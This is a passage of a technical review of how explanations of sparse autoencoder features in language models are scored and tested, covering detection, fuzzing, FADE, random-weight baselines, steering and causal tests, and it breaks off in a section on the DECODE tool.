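Simulation is the oldest of these scores and comes from OpenAI's 2023 work on neurons. The scorer reads an explanation and a text, then predicts the activation on every token. The score is the Pearson correlation between the predictions s and the real activations a:

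r = Σ(sₜ − s̄)(aₜ − ā) / √(Σ(sₜ − s̄)² · Σ(aₜ − ā)²)

Here s̄ and ā are the averages over all tokens. A score of 1 means the predictions rise and fall in exact proportion to the activations, and a score of 0 means the two have no linear relationship.

Paulo and colleagues argue that SAE features need a simpler test, because most of the variation in a sparse feature's activations comes from whether it is active at all. The scorer therefore only has to identify which texts activate the feature (detection) or which texts have the activating tokens marked (fuzzing). Both scores are the share of correct answers, so guessing gives about 0.5.

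The embedding score ranks texts by their similarity to the explanation. It is an AUC, which here means the share of pairs, each with one activating and one non-activating text, in which the activating text ranks higher.

| Score | What the scorer predicts | Cost per 100,000 features | Correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | The activation on every token | $3,600–18,700 | 0.60 |
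| Fuzzing | Whether the marked tokens are the active ones | $676 | 0.69 |
| Detection | Whether the text activates the feature | $588 | 0.59 |
| Embedding | Nothing (similarity ranks the texts) | About $50 | 0.32 |

The costs are for 100 texts per feature, with Llama 70B as the scorer for every method except embedding. Simulation is at the cheaper end only if the provider reveals the scorer's probabilities for tokens in the prompt.

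An intruder test doesn't require an explanation of the feature. A judge sees, for example, four texts that activate the feature and one that doesn't, and has to find the odd one out. Random guessing would succeed 20% of the time. A judge who does much better has probably recognised something the activating texts share, even if no explainer has described it. If the feature's existing explanation has a poor detection score, a better one may well exist.

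### When the scores disagree

One feature that Paulo and colleagues discuss scored 0.90 on fuzzing but only 0.43 on detection. Its explanation begins "Verbs that link a subject to additional information". When "is needed" was marked, the scorer could match the marked words to the explanation. Without marks, it had little evidence to use, because so many ordinary sentences contain a linking verb. The explanation described the active tokens well but not the contexts in which they are active.

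Another feature, for web addresses containing query parameters, scored 0.97 on fuzzing and 0.19 on simulation. A marked address is easy to tell from other marked text, but a simulation also has to predict where in the address the feature is active. An explanation can therefore score low on simulation even if most readers would find it adequate.

Across 800 explanations, the rank correlation with simulation scores was 0.75 for fuzzing but only 0.44 for detection. Paulo and colleagues recommend using more than one score, partly because a disagreement between scores gives a clue to what is wrong with the explanation.

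Some problems come from how the test is built. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) examined fuzzing items built with code from Delphi, the library that Paulo and colleagues released. Every incorrectly marked text had a mark at token 24, compared with 4.3% of the correctly marked ones. A rule that checked this token and ignored the explanation scored 0.978. A scorer given a few items without the answers is unlikely to learn the rule, but a model trained on such items could. The explainer had also been given 10 of the 50 test examples for every feature, which would favour explanations that fit only the examples they came from.

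### A rare feature in a balanced test

Most tests use equal numbers of activating and non-activating texts, although activating texts are rare in practice. Most of the features that Paulo and colleagues studied were active on less than 0.1% of their data. Suppose a feature is active on exactly 0.1% of texts, and a scorer with its explanation recognises 90% of those and wrongly accepts 5% of the others:

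| | Balanced test | Ordinary text |
|---|---|---|
| Activating texts | 100 | 100 |
| Non-activating texts | 100 | 99,900 |
| Correctly predicted to activate | 90 | 90 |
| Wrongly predicted to activate | 5 | 4,995 |
| Share of positive predictions that are right | 95% | 1.8% |

The last row is the precision. If h is the hit rate, f the false-alarm rate and π the share of texts that activate the feature, then

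precision = hπ / (hπ + f(1 − π))

The explanation has an accuracy of 92.5% on the balanced test, but if someone used it to predict activations in ordinary text, 98% of the texts they picked out would not activate the feature.

Even 50% precision would require a false-alarm rate of about 0.09%, and a test with 100 non-activating texts is far too small to measure that. If the scorer made no false alarms on the 100 texts, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as 3%, which would mean a precision of 2.9%. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) uses only ten non-activating sentences per feature for detection, so a perfect result is compatible with a false-alarm rate of 26%.

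Low precision does not always mean the explanation is bad. Some false alarms are mistakes by the scorer, while others come from missing activations. The score treats both the same, so someone has to read the five texts to tell which they are.

### Harder non-activating texts

Random non-activating texts are also easy to reject. Delisle and Tan (2026) found in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* that detection is harder when the inactive texts activate similar features. They tested explanations of 100 randomly chosen features in each of eight models. One language model wrote the explanations, and another used them to predict activations on up to 50 activating texts and 50 random inactive ones. They then replaced the random texts with up to 50 on which the feature was inactive but a feature with a similar direction was active.

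These are some of the AUCs for standard SAEs, with a Qwen model writing the explanations and a Mistral model scoring them:

| Model | Random inactive texts | Neighbours' texts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.75 | 0.68 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.77 | 0.67 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.82 | 0.68 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.83 | 0.68 |
| Average of all eight | 0.79 | 0.68 |

About 40% of the average advantage over guessing disappears. Gemma's lead over GPT-2 also disappears, which suggests that the lead had little to do with how precise the explanations were. Many explanations seem to describe a group of similar features rather than one feature in the group.

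The features themselves may cause part of the drop. If a feature for words starting with "S" doesn't activate on "short" because of absorption, then "short" could appear among the neighbours' texts. A scorer that accepted it would be applying the explanation correctly but would still be marked wrong.

Another protocol, from *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion* (2026), mixes easy and difficult non-activating texts. Of the 20 such texts for each feature, half have zero activation and half have a peak activation below the threshold for counting as active.

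The choice of models can matter as much as the choice of texts. For the 100 features with the largest effect on GPT-2's predictions, the AUC against random texts was 0.47 when Qwen wrote the explanations and Mistral scored them. It rose to 0.67 when Delisle and Tan swapped the two models' roles. A difference of that size between two papers' scores could easily come from their use of different explainers and scorers.

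### FADE's four measurements

A single score also doesn't show what kind of error an explanation makes. *FADE* (Puri, Jain and colleagues, 2025) measures four properties separately, using GPT-4o mini as the judge.

Clarity tests whether an explanation is precise enough for someone to write activating texts from it. The judge writes texts to fit the explanation, and the researchers compare the activations on them with those on ordinary text:

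clarity = |2P − 1|

P is the share of pairs in which the written text has the higher activation. Suppose a feature is active on 60% of the written texts and silent on all the ordinary ones. If each tie counts as half, P is 0.6 + 0.2 = 0.8 and clarity is 0.6. For a sparse feature, clarity is therefore close to the share of written texts that activate it.

Responsiveness uses the same formula on natural texts. The judge rates how clearly each text expresses the explanation, from 0 to 2, and the researchers discard the ambiguous texts rated 1. P is the share of pairs in which the text rated 2 has a higher activation than the text rated 0.

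Purity uses the same ratings to test whether the strongest activations belong only to texts that fit. The texts are in order of activation, and the formula works down the list:

purity = Σ (rⱼ − rⱼ₋₁)pⱼ

At each position j, r is the share of all fitting texts found so far, and p is the share of texts up to that position that fit. Suppose five of 100 texts fit the explanation, but five unrelated texts activate the feature more strongly and the other 90 don't activate it. Each fitting text ranks above 90 of the 95 texts that don't fit and below the other five, so responsiveness is 0.89. Purity is only 0.35, because the five texts that activate the feature most strongly don't fit the explanation. A polysemantic feature can produce this combination of scores.

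Faithfulness concerns the model's output. The researchers change the feature's activation while the model continues a text, and the judge looks for the explained concept in the continuation:

faithfulness = max(R* − R₀, 0) / (1 − R₀)

R₀ is the share of continuations that express the concept when the feature is set to zero, and R* is the highest share at any setting. If R₀ is 2% and R* is 18%, the faithfulness is 0.16.

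Two features show how the measurements distinguish different faults. Feature 128 responds to the expression "under someone's belt", but its explanation is just "belt". Clarity is low because texts written about belts rarely use the expression. Responsiveness and purity are high, probably because few of the sampled texts mention belts in any other sense. Testing only on natural texts would therefore have made a poor explanation look good. Feature 1776 responds strongly to "each", as its explanation predicts, but also to many unrelated words, which lowers both clarity and purity.

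Puri and colleagues compared Neuronpedia's explanations with their own for SAEs in layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B:

| Explanations | Features in SAE | Clarity | Responsiveness | Purity | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuronpedia | 16,000 | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.17 |
| Puri and colleagues | 16,000 | 0.57 | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.17 |
| Neuronpedia | 65,000 | 0.29 | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.13 |
| Puri and colleagues | 65,000 | 0.46 | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.15 |

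Their explanations scored better on every measure except faithfulness in the smaller SAE, where there was no difference. But they had refined their prompt using FADE on this layer, so the comparison favours them. It is still good evidence that many of Neuronpedia's explanations could be improved, since both rows cover the same features. The lower scores in the larger SAE are harder to interpret. Puri and colleagues suggest that its features make finer distinctions, which are harder for an explainer to put into words.

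FADE also exposed a weakness of simulation. Among neurons in Llama 3.1 8B, the 10% with the highest simulation scores were only slightly better than average on clarity and responsiveness, and worse on purity.

### Careful explanations with low scores

In an audit of Delphi's explanations, Parkhamchuk and Payne read those of the first 50 features in a layer 20 SAE for Gemma 2 2B. They wanted explanations that were concise, covered most activations, survived attempts to break them, had clear boundaries and mentioned any clear effect on the output. Nineteen of the 50 failed:

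- Seven were too broad or too narrow.
- Seven described the input although the feature seemed to be about the model's next token.
- Two were factually wrong. One of these, "short substrings", belonged to a feature for tokens ending in "u".
- Three were unclear or far too long. One took 89 words to say what the auditors could say in 14.

The 38% failure rate is based on only 50 features, so its confidence interval is roughly 26% to 52%. The rate also depends on the auditors' standards, since an 89-word explanation might predict activations well.

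Parkhamchuk and Payne then had researchers with experience in interpretability write explanations to the same standards. These experts could enter their own texts on Neuronpedia and amplify a feature to see its effect. They also built an AI agent with similar tools. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote the automated explanations and did the scoring. The average scores for 27 features were:

| Explanations | Detection | Fuzzing | Embedding |
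|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 58.0% | 58.9% | 85.9% |
| Agent | 80.9% | 76.5% | 87.5% |
| Delphi | 85.1% | 78.8% | 87.5% |

The experts' explanations had the best overall score for just one feature. Parkhamchuk and Payne think the experts' explanations are better and that the scorer could not handle the qualifications these explanations needed to cover noisy weak activations.

Feature 1 supports this view. Delphi's explanation, "The phrase 'so far'", scored 97.5% on detection. The expert's explanation, that the feature is active on "so" or "thus" in "so far" or "thus far" and on "to" in "to date", scored 59%. Yet it also covers every text that contains "so far", and random non-activating texts would rarely contain "thus far" or "to date". A reader who applied it properly should have scored about as well as with Delphi's, so most of the 38-point gap must come from the scorer.

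But an explanation that readers can't apply is a poor one, even if it is true. An expert explained feature 7 as grammatical words used in nonstandard ways, and this explanation scored 30.5% on detection, well below chance. Manual tests had supported it, but it leaves readers to decide what counts as nonstandard. The experts also spent some of their effort describing features' effects on the output, which helps little in predicting activations. Giving both sets of explanations to people, or to a stronger scorer, would show how much of the gap comes from the complexity of the explanations and how much from Haiku's limits as a scorer.

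Parkhamchuk and Payne also see weak evidence that the features themselves limit the scores. The best explanation from any source averaged 91.6% for five features whose activations mostly fell on one token, and 76.7% for the five with the most scattered activations.

With the score as its target, their agent tested four theories about one feature, then tried 45 times to rephrase its explanation for a 2% gain, without investigating the feature any further. A simple script scored higher than both Delphi and the agent by trying several styles of explanation and keeping the highest-scoring one. Choosing the best of many attempts partly selects for luck, so the chosen explanation needs to be scored again on texts that weren't used to choose it.

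### High scores from random networks

A good score shows that an explanation fits a feature's activations, but not that the feature represents anything the language model has learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models whose weights they had replaced with random numbers, and on the original models as they were before any training. They used Llama 3.1 70B to explain and score 100 features per SAE.

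The fuzzing scores for the random models were often close to those for the trained ones. The gap was clear in the smallest model, with 70 million parameters, but narrow in the largest, with 6.9 billion.

A model with random weights still preserves some of the text's structure. The word "plant" enters the model as the same vector every time, so an SAE can learn a feature for it, and the explanation "the word 'plant'" would be correct. Heap and colleagues found that features from random models were mostly active on one or a few different tokens. In the trained models, activations were spread over more tokens in later layers, which suggests more abstract features, but the fuzzing score didn't reflect this. When they gave each token a new random vector every time it appeared, as a control, scores fell almost to chance, so an explainer cannot get a good score from noise.

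Heap and colleagues' result means that an average explanation score should be compared with the score for a model with random weights, and perhaps supplemented with a separate measure of how abstract the features are. They do not conclude that SAEs learn nothing from trained models.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained language model and restricted the SAE instead. In one version, each feature's direction began at a random value and had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with it, which allows a turn of at most 37 degrees. In a space with 2,304 dimensions, the chance that any of 73,728 such features could reach a given direction is below 10⁻³¹⁵. Nevertheless, the abstract reports an interpretability score of 0.87 for the restricted SAEs, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. (The main text gives 0.88 for this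 version.)

The comparison is weaker evidence against explanation scores than it appears. GPT-4o mini had to separate 50 activating texts from 50 random ones, so the test measured when features are active. The encoder determines that, and this version of the SAE had a fully trained encoder. Random decoder directions do not make a feature's activations random, though they would be a serious problem for someone who wants to amplify the feature.

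A version with a frozen random encoder is a better test. Only about 30% of its features scored above 0.7. That is still a large share, given that training could adjust their activation patterns only by moving a threshold, so a few impressive examples prove little about an SAE. Korznikov and colleagues scored 200 features per SAE in a single run, so small differences such as 0.87 against 0.90 are uncertain.

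### One explanation for many features

Even a correct explanation may not distinguish its feature from others. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (McCann, 2026) examines 722 features from Gemma 2 2B and Pythia-70M that researchers had explained by hand for an earlier project. The features had only 235 different explanations among them, and 593 features (82%) shared an explanation with at least one other. The explanation for 101 of them was "plural nouns".

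McCann measures the resulting ambiguity in bits, where one bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question that halves the possibilities. Picking out one of N features takes log₂N bits. If n features share an explanation, a reader who knows it still needs log₂n bits to identify the right one. The information that explanations supply on average is therefore

I = log₂N − Σ (nₐ/N) log₂nₐ

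where nₐ is the number of features with explanation a. Suppose there are eight features, of which four are called "plural nouns", two are called "she", and two have explanations of their own. Identifying a feature takes 3 bits. The explanations leave (4/8) × 2 + (2/8) × 1 = 1.25 bits unresolved, so they supply 1.75.

Identifying one of the 722 features takes 9.50 bits of information, and the explanations provide 6.65 of them, or 70%. The remaining 2.85 bits are equivalent to a choice among about seven features. "Plural nouns" alone accounts for 0.93 of those bits.

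These figures probably exaggerate the problem for a typical SAE. The 15 most common explanations cover 45% of the features, and all of them concern singular and plural words or pronouns such as "she". A random sample of features would be far more varied. The explanations supply 81% of the possible information for Pythia but only 62% for Gemma, which McCann attributes largely to the number of Gemma features from the same conceptual area. (The stated totals for the two models, 470 and 277, also do not add up to 722, even after removing the one duplicate that McCann mentions.)

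Explanations that repeat across layers also inflate the figures. The 101 "plural nouns" features come from 18 combinations of layer and model component, each with its own SAE. Someone reading a feature page already knows which SAE the feature belongs to, so they have to choose among five or six features on average rather than 101. The 15 most common explanations contribute 2.22 of the 2.85 unresolved bits. If their features were spread evenly over the combinations that McCann lists, knowing the combination would reduce the 2.22 bits to about 0.84. Nearly half of the measured ambiguity may therefore come from counting together features from different SAEs, which a reader would not confuse.

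Some features share an explanation even within the same layer and component, including ten called "she" and nine called "he". The annotators sometimes knew of differences that the short explanations omit. Their notes on the "plural nouns" features, for example, mention algebra, scientific text and multiple languages.

McCann expects machine-written explanations to collide even more, but has not measured this. Long explanations will rarely match word for word, so a count of identical strings would probably be lower. It would also miss explanations that mean the same thing in different words, just as McCann counts "plural nouns" and "plural NPs" (noun phrases) as different.

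An ordinary detection score cannot reveal a collision, because it tests each feature separately. If two features have the same explanation and are active on the same test texts, they get the same score. McCann proposes a discrimination score that tests a feature f against its k closest neighbours, meaning the features most often active on the same texts:

D(f) = (1/k) Σ P(J(t⁺) > J(t⁻))

For each neighbour g, t⁺ is a text that activates f but not g, and t⁻ is a text that activates g but not f. J is the judge's estimate, based on f's explanation, of how likely a text is to activate f. Suppose f responds to "she" in news reports and g to "she" in novels. The explanation "she" would score about 0.5, while "'she' in news reports" could score close to 1. With eight neighbours and four pairs of texts for each, the test covers 32 pairs per feature.

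McCann has not run this test. Delisle and Tan ran a similar one using texts from neighbouring features, and their average AUC of 0.68 suggests that typical explanations distinguish a feature from its neighbours somewhat, but not well. McCann's alternative, which takes less work, is to divide each detection score by the number of features that share the explanation. That would reduce a score of 0.95 for "plural nouns" to 0.009, which is too harsh when most of the other 100 features with that explanation belong to different SAEs. An explainer could also avoid the penalty by changing a word in the explanation.

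### Comparisons that scores can support

Explanation scores are most reliable when only the explanation changes. In tests by Paulo and colleagues, real explanations scored far higher on fuzzing than random ones, and features from an untrained SAE scored only 0.55. A score near 0.5 is therefore a good reason to inspect an explanation, but the experts' low scores suggest it shouldn't be discarded automatically.

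Scores also detect differences between explainers. FADE gave Llama 3.2 1B's explanations an average purity of 0.35 and GPT-4o's 0.73, with the same features and judge. Adding 20 worked examples to the explainer's prompt raised clarity from 0.53 to 0.61. Such averages can help in choosing an explainer even if the score for any one feature is unreliable.

Explanation scores may be less useful to people judging single features. In the *DECODE* study, experts reviewing explanations made only limited use of scores in their decisions. One expert disregarded them because they seemed to reflect how ambiguous the activating examples were, rather than whether the explanation was faithful to the feature.

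## What a feature does to the model's output

Most explanation scores measure how well an explanation predicts a feature's activations, so an explanation can score perfectly without describing how the feature affects the model's output. For example, Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe feature 5635 in an SAE for layer 19 of Gemma 2 2B. The explanation based on its activating texts was "References to political events and milestones", but the feature promotes tokens about days, weeks and months. Perhaps it helps the model predict when a political event took place. The explanation doesn't mention time, though it could still fit every recorded activation.

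People can make three separate claims about such a feature:

- An input claim concerns what activates the feature. Texts about political events activate feature 5635.
- An output claim concerns what the feature promotes. It makes words such as "week" more likely.
- A reliance claim concerns whether the model uses the feature. Without it, the model would predict dates in political texts less well.

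An explanation such as "political events" doesn't specify which claim it makes, and each claim needs its own test.

### Reading the promoted tokens

The quickest way to test a claim about how a feature affects the output is to compute w = U · LayerNorm(v), where v is the feature's direction and the matrix U has one row for each token. The result w contains a score for each token. For example, if v is (0, 0.8, −0.6) and we leave out LayerNorm, a token with the row (0, 1, −1) scores 1.4, so the feature promotes it. A token with the row (1, 0, 0) scores 0, and one with (0, −1, 0) scores −0.8, so the feature suppresses the latter.

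This calculation skips every layer between the SAE and the output, and those layers can change the feature's effect. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) gives the example of feature 9508 in layer 8 of a Gemma 2 model. Its promoted tokens are all spellings of "primary", a word the feature also activates strongly on, but they did not predict what happened when the feature was amplified. Moderate amplification did not make the model write "primary", and much stronger amplification made it repeat "school", as if the previous word had been "primary".

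Conversely, feature 8827 in layer 22 promotes forms of "hair", none of which are among the tokens that activate it most strongly. Amplifying the feature produced a coherent sentence about a girl whose hair was a mess.

Arad and colleagues computed an input score and an output score for 100 random features in each layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. The input score is the share of a feature's top-activating tokens that are also among the 20 tokens it promotes most. The output score measures how much amplifying the feature raises a promoted token's probability after the neutral prompt "In my experience,". Features in early layers tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero, while the opposite was true in late layers. Few features scored high on both. Promoted tokens are therefore better evidence about output in late layers than in early ones. *Circuit Insights* makes promoted tokens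 optional in its explanations because they can be noisy and its validation step cannot check them.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues also use TokenChange, which measures the effect directly. They amplify a feature on 32 random passages and record the average change in each token's score. This still takes little compute, and it includes the effects of later layers.

### Steering and the choice of strength

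Steering means changing a feature's strength while the model generates text. The usual method adds the feature's direction to the model's vector at each token:

h′ = h + c · v

Here h is the original vector, v is the direction scaled to length one, and c is the strength. A negative c pushes the model in the opposite direction. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) instead sets the feature's activation to a fixed value.

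A suitable strength c depends on the length of h. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, measured an average length of about 1,577 in Qwen3 1.7B and 35 in Llama 3.1 8B. They therefore tried strengths up to 1,000 in Qwen, where a strength of 10 would have little effect, but only up to 10 in Llama.

If c is too large, the text breaks down. The "hair" feature eventually made the model write "hair" over and over, which a test that only counts related words would score as a success. Gur-Arieh and colleagues limit the breakdown by choosing strengths that change the model's next-token probabilities by a fixed amount. Broken text can also be hard to detect. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen found conditions in which standard checks for loops and length found no broken text, although the variety of words had fallen to a third of its normal level.

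Testing only one strength can also mislead. One Qwen feature is explained as "AI self-disclaimer", based on the texts that activate it most strongly. Without steering, 87.5% of the model's answers to questions about its identity contained a disclaimer. Amplifying the feature should have produced more disclaimers, but at a strength of 1,000 there were none. At 500, the answers instead read like those of a contemplative philosopher, though only a minority were fully coherent. A similar feature in Gemma 2 2B made the model answer with a collective "we" at a strength of −200, with no sign of broken text.

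The direction of steering also matters. In a toy model in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, steering the wrong way had a measured effect of exactly zero because the model's final ReLU removed the change. Even successful steering may affect more than its target. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (2026) reports that steering one feature rarely avoids side effects, although easily computed statistics about the feature can partly predict them.

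Selecting features by their output scores improves steering. Arad and colleagues tested this with Gemma 2 9B on AxBench, a steering benchmark. The score rose from 0.293 with unfiltered features to 0.546 with selected ones at layer 20, and from 0.387 to 0.470 at layer 31. Both gains are smaller than the two- to threefold improvement they describe. Prompting the model without steering scored about 1.07.

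### Combining input and output evidence

Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested each explanation in two ways. For the input test, Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote five sentences that should activate the feature and five that should not. The explanation passed if the average activation was higher on the first five.

For the output test, the model continued three open-ended prompts, such as "I think", with the feature at four different strengths. GPT-4o mini then read these 12 texts alongside two similar sets made by steering random features, and chose the set that best matched the explanation. Guessing would succeed a third of the time. These are the pass rates for Gemma 2 SAEs trained on the vector that passes between layers:

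| Evidence behind the explanation | Input test | Output test |
|---|---|---|
| Activating texts | 56.6% | 49.2% |
| Promoted tokens | 50.1% | 56.5% |
| TokenChange | 44.7% | 54.9% |
| All three, in one prompt | 66.6% | 64.9% |
| All three explanations, joined together | 57.7% | 66.9% |

Explanations from a prompt containing all the evidence did better on both tests than explanations from any one source, so output evidence also helped the explainer describe the feature's input. Explanations from promoted tokens don't always do better than those from activating texts on the output test, however. For the equivalent Llama 3.1 8B SAEs, they passed 64.2% of the time, compared with 71.8% for explanations from activating texts.

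The input test is lenient. An explanation passes even if its feature activates only weakly on one of the five sentences meant to activate it and not at all on the other nine. Explanations written from activating texts still failed for 43% of the Gemma features, which is further evidence that many such explanations are poor even as descriptions of what activates a feature.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues also compared the two kinds of explanation by hand for 100 features. The explanations were similar for 41 features. For 23, the promoted tokens suggested a broader concept than the activating texts did, and for another 23, the two explanations described different aspects of the feature that made sense together, as with feature 5635. For the remaining 13, the explanations had no clear connection. The sample included only explanations that had passed both tests, so the disagreements don't simply reflect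 one explanation being wrong.

Output evidence can also help find activations for features that appear dead. The researchers took 1,850 features that appeared dead on Neuronpedia and built test prompts from their promoted tokens and output-based explanations. The prompts activated 62% of the features from SAEs trained on the vector passed between layers, but only 9.1% of those from SAEs trained on the output of the model's MLP layers, which process each token separately. In 73% of the successful cases, a single token after the start-of-text marker was enough. Such a prompt is unlike ordinary text, so it shows that the feature can activate but gives little evidence of when it normally does.

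### High scores and failed causal tests

In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) gave an early warning about relying on explanations of neurons. They tested 300 of GPT-4's explanations of neurons in GPT-2 XL, all with simulation scores of at least 0.8, which only 0.6% of the neurons reached. The neurons activated on only 64% of the test cases that fitted their explanations, and the explanations fitted only half of the cases that activated the neurons.

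Huang and colleagues then ran a causal test, swapping neurons' values between prompts. For example, the model should complete "The year after 2023 is" with 2024. If a neuron represents the year, giving it the value it has for "The year after 2000 is" should change the answer to 2001. Other tasks included converting units, changing verb tenses and naming capitals. They swapped the values of increasing shares of a layer's neurons, selected at random, by the score of a relevant explanation, or by how closely the neuron's activations tracked the relevant tokens.

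On most tasks, selecting neurons by their explanations worked no better than selecting them at random, though explanations about numbers did somewhat better. Selecting neurons by their activations worked far better. In the first layer, the 20% of neurons that best tracked the tokens accounted for 80% of the causal effect. The activations therefore contained information about which neurons mattered, much of which was missing from the explanations.

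The result is weaker evidence against any single explanation, because Huang and colleagues found no task in which changing one neuron changed the model's behaviour. Even a perfect explanation of one neuron would therefore have failed. SAE features are supposed to spread concepts less widely than neurons do, but their low faithfulness scores on FADE suggest that explanations of features also often fail to predict effects.

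### Finding a feature's role in the weights

In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) look for a feature's role without running any text through the model. Comparing the feature's encoder row with the model's input vectors for tokens suggests what activates it, and comparing its decoder direction with the matrix U suggests what it promotes. They count a feature as semantic if its top ten tokens are similar in spelling and in the model's vectors for them, and if its effect is concentrated on a few tokens.

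By this standard, an average of 24% of features per layer in Gemma 2 2B and 26% in Gemma 2 9B promote a coherent group of tokens. In Llama 3.1 8B, the share rises from almost zero in the early layers to more than half in the last one. When Liu and Deng used the encoder instead, the share in Llama was high in the earliest layers and negligible after the first third of the model. This fits Arad and colleagues' finding that features in early layers mostly reflect the input, while those in late layers mostly reflect the output.

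The exact shares depend on thresholds that Liu and Deng chose by inspection, though the pattern across layers was stable when they varied the thresholds. The spelling requirement is also strict. A feature like 5635 could fail it despite having a clear output, because words such as "day", "week" and "month" are spelled so differently.

To test these predictions, they set semantic features to zero on the prompts that activated them most strongly and measured the change in the score of each feature's top token. In 88–100% of pairs, the change was larger for the semantic feature than for a comparable non-semantic one. Median changes ranged from 0.8 to 7.1 for semantic features and from 0.02 to 0.13 for the others. Zeroing weaker activations would presumably have smaller effects.

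Some features instead affect attention. They may change which earlier tokens a token attends to, or how likely later tokens are to attend to it. When Liu and Deng removed features that the weights had linked to attention, the targeted attention changed more than when they removed comparable features. The median ratio between the two changes was at least 43 for features of the first kind and at least 9 for the second. Such a feature can be important in the model even if the tokens it promotes look like nonsense.

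### One feature with many effects

The same feature can also have different effects in different texts. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, measured this by removing a feature in up to 64 contexts and recording the change in the scores of all possible next tokens:

Δ = scores without the feature − scores with it

They then calculated the cosine similarity between the changes in each pair of contexts. If removing a feature lowers the score of "France" by 2 in one text and by 1 in another, and changes nothing else, the similarity is 1. If a feature helps the model copy a word, removing it might lower only the score of "apple" in one text and only that of "car" in another. The similarity would then be 0 even though the feature has the same function in both texts, because the tokens it promotes depend on the context.

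Hoang and colleagues looked for features of this second kind in Gemma 2 2B, using four tasks such as copying a word from an earlier random sequence. They selected features that were active on at least 90% of a task's examples. In one task, the model had to assign arbitrary labels to groups of words, and its performance depended on the selected features as a group. Removing nine selected features from one SAE reduced the model's accuracy from 100% to 18.4%, while removing nine other features with similar activations left it at 93.6% on average.

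Few of the selected features had a consistent effect. The four tasks and three SAEs produced 239 selections, with some features selected in more than one task. Only three selections had effects that mostly pointed in one direction, and three more had effects confined to a few directions. Another 74 had diffuse effects, and 159 fitted none of the categories.

Features involved in recalling a city's country were more orderly but still rarely had one consistent effect. Only 25 of the 10,632 features with enough data did, or about 0.2%. Depending on the SAE, 14–36% had effects with some simpler structure, usually involving several directions. These results cover one layer of one small model on highly structured prompts, and the categories depend on chosen cutoffs. Even so, it is risky to assume that a feature tested in one text will have the same effect in another.

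### Does a missing effect refute an explanation?

If a feature's explanation is "the word 'primary'" and steering the feature doesn't change the model's output, the explanation can still correctly describe which inputs activate the feature. A feature that reliably detects a word is also useful for searching or sorting text.

It is also hard to show that a feature lacks an effect. The feature may act through attention, or the test may have used the wrong strength, task or texts. Other features may also compensate for its absence, so testing it alone can miss its contribution. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen found that suppressing any one of three Qwen features did not damage answers about recipes or car tyres, but suppressing all three together filled some answers with placeholder text. A strict detector flagged 7 of 72 answers produced with all three suppressed, compared with 6 of 2,400 when the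 researchers made equally large changes in random directions.

People seldom read an explanation as a claim only about which inputs activate the feature. If a feature's explanation is "harmful requests", they may expect the model to use the feature when deciding whether to refuse. Gur-Arieh and colleagues argue that what a feature represents depends on both its causes and its effects. Huang and colleagues accept that a failed causal test might have used the wrong task, but think each failure should reduce confidence that the explanation is informative about the model's behaviour.

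Both positions are reasonable because they concern different claims. Finding no effect on the output is not evidence against "activates on the word 'primary'", but it is evidence against "the model uses this feature to represent 'primary'". That evidence is stronger the more strengths, contexts and related features the researchers tested.

A positive result needs care as well. Lamsiyah and colleagues point out that an edit can change the output by a route that the model does not normally use. Strong steering is therefore better evidence for an output claim than for reliance. To test reliance, researchers can remove only what the feature contributes to a normal text:

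h′ = h − a · d

To remove a feature's contribution at a token, subtract ad from the model's activation vector h, where a is the feature's activation on that token and d is its decoder direction. This leaves the rest of h intact, including anything the SAE failed to reconstruct. For feature 5635, the test would be to make this change in political texts and see whether the model becomes worse at predicting dates.

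## Deciding whether the explanation or the feature is at fault

A better explanation can resolve some mismatches, but in other cases it only describes a flaw in the feature. In *SAGE*, Han, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested a transcoder feature from Qwen3-4B whose explanation was English negative contractions using "n't". The feature did not activate on "won't" or "don't". Further tests showed that it activates only on "can't", so changing the explanation to "can't" resolves the mismatch.

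Kim and colleagues describe a feature in an SAE for Gemma 2 9B that activates on "station", "static" and "Stanford" but apparently not on "state". Adding this exception to the explanation would make it accurate but leave the gap in the feature, as with "starts with S, except 'short'".

Neither feature activates on text that fits its original explanation. A reasonable way to tell the two cases apart is to check whether a short new explanation predicts the feature's activations on untested text. If it does, the old explanation was at fault. If each new batch of text requires another exception, the feature is probably at fault.

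The answer also depends on what someone wants the feature for. A correct explanation does not make the "can't" feature any more useful to someone looking for negative contractions in general.

### Five diagnoses in three stages

Kim and colleagues built *DECODE* to help researchers decide whether the explanation or the feature is at fault across a whole SAE. The SAE they use has 16,384 features and comes from layer 31 of Gemma 2 9B. For each feature, the tool has 20 activating examples, five from each quarter of the activation distribution. It also has three explanations of the feature, one each from Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Each explanation has a fuzzing score, a detection score and an embedding score, so each feature has nine scores.

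SAE features have no answer key, so DECODE uses agreement among the explainers as a substitute. Kim and colleagues borrow this idea from qualitative research, where several people interpret the same material separately and then compare their results. The tool splits the explanations into phrases, groups phrases with similar meanings, and calculates a consensus score:

S = (1/N) Σ Wₖ(Eₖ − 1)/(N − 1)

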